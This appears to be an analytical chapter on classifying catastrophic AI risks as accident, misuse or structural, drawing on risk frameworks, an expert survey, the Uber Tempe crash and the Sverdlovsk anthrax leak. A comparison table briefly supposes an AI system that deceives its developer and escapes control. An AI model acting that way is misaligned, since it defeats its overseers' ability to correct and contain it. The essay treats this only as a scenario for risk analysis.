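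This scheme also splits accidents, but differently from Google DeepMind's. If an AI agent overloads a power line, Google DeepMind's researchers would ask what the agent knew, while someone who thinks in terms of organisational risks would ask why the electricity company let the agent control the line without a backup. The second question often seems more useful after a disaster, because a company can change its procedures even if nobody fully understands the AI system.

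A race is only one kind of structural risk, so a reader who takes "AI race" to mean all of it will miss other kinds. A company that would not have to pay for most of the damage from its product has a reason to take excessive risks even if it has no competitors. The custom of publishing powerful models, which Kilian discusses, is not a race either.

### Coding 1,725 risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks. One of its two classifications describes the cause of each risk. It records whether people or AI systems cause the risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after an AI system is deployed. A further option covers entries that do not specify an answer or do not fit.

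This coding works well for an attack. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan a bombing is a human who causes harm intentionally after deployment. The coding is less informative about a race between companies, whose managers hurry on purpose but do not intend a catastrophe. If we code the cause as human and unintentional, we code the race the same way as an engineer's typing error. None of the three answers shows that each company hurried because the others did.

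The repository also classifies risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains, one of which is "competitive dynamics". Readers can therefore find races under that subdomain, even though the causal coding doesn't show what makes them distinctive.

### How experts rate competition

A classification does not rank risks by severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess the repository's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which participants anonymously give ratings and reasons, see each other's answers, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

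Participants rated the severity only of risks they knew something about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

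Assuming companies and governments carried on as before, experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from competition by 2030 at 16.6%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. These estimates have considerable statistical uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for competition is 12.0% to 21.6%. The study is good evidence that the panel took competition as seriously as the more obvious dangers, but it does not establish which is worst.

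With pragmatic efforts, the experts' estimate for competition fell by about ten percentage points to 7%, and their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by about nine points to 12%. Saeri and colleagues note that a higher estimate has more room to fall, but that doesn't fully explain this result, because the estimate for competition started lower and still fell slightly further. The experts may believe that a race is relatively easy to slow down.

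The 7% supports only limited conclusions, though, because the scenario did not specify what the efforts would be. The main difficulty in a race is getting competitors to take costly precautions at all, and assuming that companies and governments are making a serious effort means assuming that they have already solved part of this problem. The lower figure may show how dangerous the experts think a well-managed competition would be, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anybody will manage the competition well.

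The categories also overlap. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems, so the damage would come from those systems. An AI model that helps somebody design a biological weapon could come under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. We therefore cannot add the percentages together. They also don't show what share of the danger is structural, a question Whittlestone and her colleague had already warned against asking.

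When Saeri and colleagues let all participants choose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most frequent choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. Perhaps people find it easier to worry about a weapon than about the circumstances that lead someone to build it. The specialists who rated the severity of competition may also have been more concerned about it than the other participants were.

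Two features of the study probably make its numbers look more alarming than they are. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and earlier research has found that experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low. More than a million deaths qualified, but so did a financial loss above $100 billion, which a very destructive hurricane can cause without seriously damaging humanity as a whole.

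The panel also assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and it considered users and the general public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition can weaken both responsible groups, because a developer under pressure has reasons to cut its own precautions and to lobby for weaker rules. They add that some disagreements about responsibility depend on how much weight people give to proximate and distant causes. More data would not settle these disagreements.

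### Extinction risks by number, knowledge and intent

A classification that covers asteroids and nuclear war as well as AI needs other distinctions. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) begins with natural risks, such as an asteroid impact or a deadly new disease that nobody created. It sorts the risks that people create into six further types, according to how many people it takes to trigger them, whether those people foresee the harm and whether they intend it.

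| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| They do not foresee the harm | Unseen risk, such as a physics experiment with unexpected effects | Latent risk, such as the burning of fossil fuels before anyone understood the climate |
| They foresee the harm but do not intend it | Accident risk, such as an engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory | Commons risk, such as a failure to act together on climate change |
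| They intend the harm | Malicious risk, such as terrorists who release a virus | Conflict risk, such as war or genocide |

A risk can move from one type to another as people learn more. For many decades, people burned fossil fuels without realising that this would change the climate. Now they know, but each country still has reasons to leave the most expensive cuts to the others. The remedy also changes, because research and early warning can uncover a latent risk, while a commons risk calls for cooperation between people who already understand the danger.

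Conflict risk is the most valuable addition to the three-way division. Soldiers harm each other on purpose, so it would be strange to call the harm an accident. Yet most governments that go to war do not want destruction for its own sake, and there is often a settlement that all sides would prefer to fighting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that wars resemble commons risks in this respect. The outbreak of war in 1914, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to illustrate structural risk, fits better under conflict risk than under malicious use or accident.

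Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend different ways to prevent different types of catastrophe. For accidents, they recommend failsafe systems, learning from organisations with very good safety records, and insurance that makes the responsible party pay for the expected damage. They recommend combating extremism to prevent malicious harm. For commons and conflict risks, they suggest international institutions and a stronger political voice for future generations.

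Intent also affects whom we blame. The fear of blame can make people more careful, but it can also make them hide a danger, which prevents others from dealing with it. This is a reason not to rely on punishment alone, especially for accidents, where an honest report from the people responsible may be the only warning.

The origin of a danger does not always explain why people fail to prevent it. Asteroids approach the Earth naturally, but a system for deflecting them would protect every country, including those that had not paid for it, so each government has a reason to wait for another to build one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that doing too little to prevent a risk is itself likely to be a tragedy of the commons, whatever the source of the risk.

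The origin of a catastrophe matters less once it has begun, so some researchers also classify risks by how the damage spreads and how it could eventually reach everyone. Under this scheme, an engineered virus released by terrorists would be malicious in origin and cascading in its spread, because the outbreak grows through many small steps. An effective vaccine would help in the same way if the virus had escaped from a laboratory by accident. The distinction between malicious use, accident and structural risk is therefore most useful for prevention and of limited use in treating victims.

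### Too few companies for a commons

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place the boundary between "few" and "many" at roughly 100,000 to a million people. They do not regard it as sharp, and they think most plausible risks require either far fewer people, such as a company or a military unit, or far more, such as the population of a major power.

These definitions put a race between AI companies in the wrong category. Suppose five companies employ 25,000 people in total, and far fewer decide when to release a model. If the managers foresee a possible catastrophe but do not intend it, the race counts as an accident risk. But they keep racing because each would lose by stopping alone, and the same incentive makes climate change a commons risk.

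Separating the number of people from the structure of their incentives is a better way to save the classification than counting more people. Five companies can have a coordination problem just as five million drivers can, although the companies could meet more easily. Counting the investors, chip makers and customers that the companies need would add millions of people, but a customer who asks a chatbot for a recipe hardly triggers a catastrophe in the sense that the managers do.

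Bostrom (2019) uses incentives more directly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The philosopher's question is what kind of technological discovery could destroy civilisation unless people greatly improved their ability to govern themselves. He calls such a discovery a vulnerability and describes four types:

- In type 1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people who want to cause mass destruction can do it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials.
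- In type 2a, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so, for example because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war is likely to win.
- In type 2b, a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. A much more severe form of global warming would be an example.
- In type 0, a technology has a hidden danger, and people cause the devastation inadvertently. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to consider whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

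Type 1 roughly corresponds to malicious use, and type 0 to an accident that nobody foresees. Types 2a and 2b are both structural. The game with improved sensors and hidden missiles is type 2a, because it gives a government a reason to do something terrible. In type 2b, each actor's contribution to the harm is too small to matter much.

The AI race is still difficult to place because it combines the small number of actors in type 2a with the unintended harm of type 2b. Its few powerful competitors have an incentive to take risks, but none to cause devastation. One unlucky company could be enough to cause the catastrophe, whereas no single driver could ruin the climate.

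### The same scenarios in four schemes

The table below classifies five scenarios under four of the schemes. Some placements are debatable, and the column for Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assumes that the damage could grow large enough to threaten extinction.

| Scenario | Bengio and colleagues | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
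|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cult uses AI to make a pathogen and releases it | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious |
| An AI system deceives its developer and escapes control | Malfunction | Misalignment | Rogue AI | Accident, or unseen if nobody foresaw the danger |
| An AI agent overloads a power grid because it lacks information | Malfunction | Mistake | Organisational risk | Accident, or unseen if nobody foresaw the danger |
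| Three companies cut their testing to keep up with each other, and one releases a dangerous system | Malfunction, with competition as a market failure | Structural, combined with misalignment or a mistake | AI race | Accident |
| People let AI take over more and more decisions until they have little influence left | Systemic | Structural | AI race, if competition drives it | Commons, or latent if nobody foresaw the danger |

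All four schemes treat the cult much the same way. They differ most over the three companies, where the choice of scheme also matters most in practice. An investigator who classifies the event as a malfunction will probably examine the system that failed, while one who classifies it as a race will also want to know what the other two companies were doing.

Each scheme makes something easy to overlook. Bengio and colleagues discuss malfunctions and the pressures that lead to them in different chapters, so a reader can miss the connection. Google DeepMind judges both misuse and misalignment against the developer's intentions, so its scheme barely covers developers whose own plans are harmful or reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize races, which can draw attention away from the danger that a company without rivals can pose to everyone else.

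Cotton-Barratt and colleagues emphasize numbers, which makes it easy to overlook a coordination problem among a small group. Their advice for accidents includes failsafe systems and better routines. The three companies may already know how to build and follow these, but each lacks a reason to believe that the other two will do the same.

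## Where does accident end and structural risk begin?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, though some accounts call her a passenger. The crash looks like an accident, since nobody wanted it to happen, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to illustrate structural causes because they think commercial pressure led Uber's engineers to take risks. The case is useful for testing the boundary between accident and structural risk because investigators reconstructed the last seconds in detail and journalists looked into the company's motives.

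### The crash in Tempe

Most of the reliable facts come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An employee, called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

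The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classified her as a vehicle that was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
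| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer around her, and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down gradually and sounded an alert |

Whenever the classification changed, the software did not use the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

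Uber's car had two emergency braking systems, although many accounts say that Uber had switched off "the" emergency brake. Volvo's system turned off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a British research organisation staged the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down a great deal.

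Uber's software could also brake, but when very hard braking was needed, it first waited one second so that it could check whether the danger was real and the operator could take over. It did not alert her when this second began. If it then calculated that the hardest braking it allowed would not prevent a collision, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at that limit from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, assuming the brakes reached full force at once.

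The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person.

### What is known about commercial pressure

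Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute the disabled brake to the engineers' fear of comparison with competitors, but the companies gave the NTSB technical reasons. Both Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Uber said it held back its own braking because false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's early findings, gives Uber's aim as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

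These explanations do not exclude a commercial motive. A car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the driver behind it and also makes a poor impression in a demonstration. But the claim that Uber disabled the brakes because of its competitors is less certain than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest.

There is better evidence that the company was in a hurry. Dara Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving unit when he became chief executive, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Uber's cars needed human intervention every 13 miles on average, and Google's every 5,600. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, which draws on the same reporting, says employees were anxious to impress Khosrowshahi on a test ride planned for April. Some of this comes from unnamed sources, but Uber itself told the NTSB that having one operator per car allowed it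 to put more test cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log.

Uber wanted to test more, and probably wanted to show quick progress, but we can only infer how much of this was due to its rivals. The NTSB did not mention competition in any of its 19 findings. It criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's weak oversight.

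### Four tests

One way to classify the crash is by its proximate cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, so by this test the crash was an accident due to human error. The test is easy to apply and distinguishes Herzberg's death from a murder, but it also tends to put the blame on whoever was closest. An employee told Business Insider that "people were blaming everything on her."

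Even in Tempe, though, the last step is not obvious. The operator looked away first, and the software held back the brakes several seconds later. The more serious problem follows from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original argument. Incentives are never the last step before a harm, so the test can't help us tell accidents from structural risk, although it can help us tell them from malicious use.

A test of foresight depends on whether the people responsible knew of the danger. In Tempe, they knew a good deal. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators encountered them on the roads, but the software made no allowance for them. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones. Fortune (2018) reports that Uber removed the second person from its cars despite some employees' safety concerns. According to *Uber Reportedly Warned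 of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018), a leaked email had also warned senior managers about frequent accidents.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, concluded in a separate statement that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place. His definition does not explain why the company accepted the risk. Managers can ignore a warning because they are lazy, or because they expect to lose their jobs if they fall behind, and only the second reason is structural. People can also fail to foresee a structural risk, as they did for decades with fossil fuels. We can therefore use foresight to judge how much to blame someone, but not to identify where the pressure came from.

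The replacement test comes closest to the definition of structural risk. We imagine a careful, competent person in the same post and ask whether she would have done much the same. The answer is mixed for the operator. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and that they watch less carefully as the machine gets better. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A more conscientious person would probably not have watched television, but she might well have been daydreaming.

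For the engineers, the answer is closer to no. The NTSB accepts that a short delay in braking may be reasonable in an experimental system. But a careful engineer could have alerted the operator at the start of the delay, or let the car brake hard to lessen the impact of an unavoidable collision. After the crash, Uber also solved the conflict with Volvo's brakes by changing its radar frequencies and deciding which system had priority when.

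The replacement test gives different answers at different levels of a company, because "the same post" comes with pressures that someone higher up may be able to remove. A careful manager who had to impress Khosrowshahi by April might have taken many of the same risks. If we replace Khosrowshahi instead, his successor could have postponed the ride or told everyone that safety came first, which would mean the pressure on the manager resulted from one person's decision. But the successor would still have had to worry about investors and a better-performing rival. Anyone who uses the test should therefore say whom they are replacing and what they are holding fixed.

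The final test is whether fixing one organisation would be enough to prevent the harm. Uber restored the second operator, installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away, stopped delaying emergency braking and created a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. By this test, the crash was an accident that one company could have prevented.

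The answer changes if we want to prevent the next crash, which may involve another company. The NTSB noted that Uber was one of many developers testing on public roads and that 21 states had no rules for such tests. It asked the federal road safety agency to make developers submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, and asked Arizona to approve test plans in advance. A general rule may be needed even when the risk is not structural, because several companies may be making a mistake they would gladly correct once a regulator told them about it. The risk is structural if the companies understand the problem but each would lose too much by correcting it alone.

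Uber made its repairs while its cars were off the road, so they do not settle whether it could have made them while trying to catch up with competitors. When it started again in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A company trying to catch up would find it hard to accept such restrictions voluntarily. On the present evidence, the crash was mainly an accident caused by one badly run organisation, though pressure to make progress contributed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right to look for that pressure, but Uber also neglected easy precautions that no competitor prevented it from taking.

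### The argument over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023) makes a complaint much like Landsberg's about AI in general. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. "Misuse" is misleading because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. But most people are somewhat selfish, and some will accept a small risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. If the worst then happens, calling it an "accident" makes it sound like bad luck, although the developers should have known better and some probably did.

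Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear power station that partly melted down in 1979, assigned a lot of blame, and nobody thought the word "accident" in its name excused the operators. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

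Byrnes also thought the distinction between intended and unintended outcomes was too useful to lose. If an AI system kills everyone, the people who switched it on either wanted that or did not. Newcomers often assume that the danger must come from villains, even after Byrnes has told them repeatedly that he means systems nobody can control. Rob Bensinger agreed that the two concepts are natural, even if the words are not ideal. He would count a would-be dictator's loss of control over his own AI system as an accident, because what the dictator wanted makes no difference if he could not get the system to do it.

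Bensinger also saw a practical problem with replacing "accident" with a harsher word such as "recklessness". Researchers who do not feel reckless may decide that the warning is meant for someone else. In his view, the main fault of "accident" is that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes accepted this and gave the example of two countries that each use AI to win a war and together wipe out humanity. The systems did what the generals asked, and neither side need be villainous, so the catastrophe is neither an accident in his sense nor misuse.

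Much of the quarrel is therefore about the connotations of "accident", and on that Byrnes and Shah have the better case, since engineers and investigators routinely find people at fault for accidents. The disagreement about policy would remain whatever word they used. Byrnes thinks somebody has to work out how to build highly capable AI safely, because he doubts that the world can put it off forever. Krueger replied that people could agree not to build it, and that "never" is easier to coordinate around than "not until it is safe". Research should help if developers don't know how to build it safely, but research alone will not be enough if they would cut corners even with that knowledge.

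### Degrees of fault

The alternative that Krueger came to favour comes from law, which distinguishes more than two states of mind. A comment under the post by Sam Clarke and Whittlestone sets out five levels:

- **Intent:** the person wants the harm to happen.
- **Oblique intent:** the person wants something else but knows that the harm will follow. A textbook example is a man who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo.
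- **Recklessness:** the person knows there is a chance of harm and goes ahead.
- **Negligence:** the person does not know of the danger but should have.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

Several levels of fault are clearly better than two categories. Hardly anything about the Tempe crash belongs on the lowest level. Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, so using software that didn't account for such pedestrians looks more like recklessness than negligence. But the NTSB found that the company did not adequately recognise how inattentive its operators would become, which sounds like negligence.

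However, the scale grades individuals and leaves out their circumstances. If five chief executives are each reckless because the other four are, the scale counts five separate cases of recklessness. Competition can also make recklessness harder to grade. In law, taking a risk usually counts as reckless only if the risk is unreasonable. An executive who releases a poorly tested system may say, perhaps sincerely, that a less careful rival would otherwise have released a worse one. To decide whether that makes the risk reasonable, a court would have to study the competition between developers.

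The scale also helps with Shah's worry. Whether someone deserves blame and whether replacing him would have helped are separate questions. If every plausible successor would have taken the same risk, firing him will not make anyone safer, but he can still deserve blame for risking other people's lives.

### Three theories of industrial accidents

Sociologists and engineers argued about this boundary for decades before AI researchers did. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. He was responding largely to Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined in a way that confused the control room operators.

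Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly, or with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in one department rarely spreads to the rest. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected occasional disasters from combinations of faults that would be harmless on their own. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

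He also thought that managing such systems involves two conflicting requirements that no organisation can fully meet. People on the spot must be free to improvise when unexpected interactions occur, but tight coupling requires strict central control because it leaves no time for discussion.

The Tempe crash has some of these features. Two braking systems, each meant to save lives, could not run together, and 1.2 seconds left little time to improvise. But the fatal combination was fairly easy to understand. Uber's design relied on the operator when the software would not brake, and the company had the means to find out that its operators were looking at their phones.

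Perrow's accidents pass the replacement test because better operators would not prevent them. Yet they do not depend on competition or bad incentives, and even a monopoly with unlimited money could have one. They are structural only in that they arise from the machine's structure. An agreement among rivals to slow down would not address that cause, because it would not make a complex system simple. Perrow recommended abandoning some technologies, including nuclear power.

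The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen put more weight on everyday pressures. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described work as happening within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes intolerable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do things to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People notice at once when they save money or effort, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

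Backup protections make the drift harder to see. If a plant has three safeguards and somebody neglects one, nothing happens, so the neglect seems harmless. Somebody in another department may neglect the second for equally good reasons. Each person's margin of safety then depends on what the others have done, and eventually an ordinary slip causes a disaster. Rasmussen thought that if that slip had not happened, another would probably have done the same damage later.

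This describes Uber very well. A tablet computer made note-taking easier, so the company removed the second operator. Supervisors had cameras pointing at the drivers but rarely watched the recordings. The engineers could hold back the brakes because they counted on an attentive driver. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB, which must have made these decisions look safe.

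Rasmussen's account also shows why accident and structural risk are so hard to separate. The final slip is an accident, but the drift that made it deadly comes from pressures on everyone. This drift can happen without competition between companies, for example in a public hospital with a tight budget.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, gave a more hopeful answer. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents, such as US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station. They found that these organisations train constantly, have several people check the same thing, and reward people for reporting mistakes. They also found that the organisations partly escape Perrow's dilemma by switching between two ways of working. In normal times a carrier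 follows its chain of command, but when something goes wrong on deck, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

These findings count against the idea that disaster is inevitable, though how strongly is disputed. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the record to favour the optimists, but he found a series of alarming near misses, some of which safety measures had helped cause. An organisation can also have a good record for many years simply because the disaster it risks is rare.

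The choice of organisations matters even more for the boundary with structural risk. A navy, a government air traffic service and a regulated electricity company do not quickly lose customers to a less careful rival, and they could pay for training and duplicate staff. The Berkeley studies therefore show that a well-run organisation can resist the drift towards danger when it is protected from the pressures that Rasmussen described. They provide much less evidence that a company can do so while racing competitors.

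### Structure as a way of looking

Clarke and Whittlestone avoid the boundary problem by treating structure as a perspective. They had been confused about where the category of structural risk ended, especially when developers have incentives to skimp on safety. On their account, the Uber crash was partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, but it also had structural causes.

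They see no sense in asking what share of the risk is structural, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. Six of those ten percentage points come from scenarios that require both a race between companies and a careless engineer, two from races alone, and two from carelessness alone. Ending the race would remove eight points, or 80% of the risk, and so would ending the carelessness. The two shares add up to 160% because the six points that require both causes are counted twice, and any rule for dividing them between the causes would be arbitrary.

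A government should compare how much each measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost. In this example both measures would help equally, so the government should start with whichever is easier. Once it has taken the first measure, it should expect less from the second, because only two points would be left to remove.

In a later exchange under the post, Clarke went further and said the distinctions now seemed to him mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of the three. One could call a risk structural if it is "mostly" about incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

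But dropping the category of structural risk altogether would have drawbacks. Clarke and Whittlestone themselves point out that some risks, such as a nuclear war that better sensors make more likely, need not involve malice or incompetence. Someone who has only the categories "accident" and "misuse" will either force such a risk into one of them or leave it out.

Keeping the term "structural risk" also has an institutional benefit. Ministries and funders divide their work by category, so a perspective that everyone should adopt can easily go unassigned. If structural risk has its own heading, someone at least has to write about it. The drawback is that people working under the other headings may think they no longer need to consider incentives, which is the mistake Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out to correct.

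It seems best to keep the term "structural risk" for clear cases, where no change in any one person or organisation would make much difference, but to look for structural causes in other cases too. The Uber crash then still counts as an accident, but an investigator also has to ask who was in a hurry and why.

### When misuse becomes structural

The boundary between malicious use and structural risk is easier to draw in individual cases, because an attacker's intention is usually plain. It is harder to draw when we ask why the attacker had the means. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of researchers who publish AI models, or the methods for training them, because their reputation depends on it or a journal requires it. Someone else then uses a model to produce misinformation on a large scale. The researchers meant no harm, and if one had kept a model secret, another might soon have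 published something similar. AI could also speed up risky areas of biotechnology, whose products might later reach people who want to cause harm.

How structural such a risk is depends partly on how many people have access to the tool. Suppose each person with access has a one in a million chance of using it for a massacre, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.1% if a thousand people have access, and about 63% if a million do. With a thousand users, the police can hope to find the rare dangerous person, but with a million, arresting one would-be killer hardly changes the total, and it is more useful to ask why so many people had the tool. This shift happens at no exact number of users, just as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' division between few and many has no exact boundary.

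The killer is equally guilty in both cases, and a court should treat him the same way, but the most promising place to intervene is different. If researchers' careers depend on publishing, a ban on massacres will not slow the spread of the tool. Journals and employers could do more by also rewarding researchers who hold back dangerous details, provided that enough of these institutions do it together.

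## How do the three categories apply to real incidents?

An anthrax accident killed people in the Soviet Union in 1979, and an anthrax attack killed people in the United States in 2001. In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing entered the computer systems of real organisations. None of these events was a global catastrophe, but each had more than one kind of cause, and investigators have described them in some detail.

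### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, and Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. US agencies thought the victims had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. To find out who was right, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues worked out where the victims had been, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

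The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers relied on gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, interviews, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They could map 66 of these 77 patients, and 60 of the 66 had lived or worked in a narrow strip, about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 km away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes at an army base in the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the line for most of that day and rarely did so again that month.

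Other estimates of the death toll are higher. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that put it as high as a thousand. However, Meselson and colleagues think the government's list may include most or all of the dead.

The release itself was an accident. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes this to a miscommunication. The natural remedies are a machine that cannot start without its filter, a better handover between shifts, and a site further from people's homes. About 15,000 people lived in Compound 19 and the neighbouring army base alone.

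A prompt warning would probably also have saved lives, because inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless doctors quickly give the right antibiotics. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release, and the case table by Meselson and colleagues shows that at least 21 people had died by then.

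The outcome depended heavily on the weather and could have been worse. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. His estimate seems too high, because between 1% and 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the strip fell ill, and the same rate throughout Sverdlovsk would have meant roughly 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

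Nobody attacked Sverdlovsk, so the deaths do not count as malicious use. But although officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* describes anthrax that the Soviet Union was preparing for missiles. A programme meant to kill people calls for a ban, and one already existed. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that President Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons in 1969, and that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. The convention had no inspection system, so the Soviet Union could sign it and continue its programme in secret.

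On a structural reading, the laboratory existed because of military rivalry, and the remedy is disarmament that both sides can verify. Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American offensive biological weapons programme complicates this account. If Soviet leaders did not believe him, then distrust kept the rivalry going after one side had stopped, and mutual inspections might have ended it. If they believed him and wanted an advantage, the Soviet programme was their own choice, and different leaders could have closed it without anyone else's cooperation. The outbreak is consistent with both explanations. Inspections look useful either way, because they would have reassured Soviet leaders if they were afraid and exposed them if they were cheating.

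### The anthrax letters of 2001

*The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a review of laboratory safety, lists both Sverdlovsk and the American anthrax letters as releases from laboratories, although someone sent the letters deliberately. The first letters went out to the broadcaster Tom Brokaw and the New York Post a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later ones went to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

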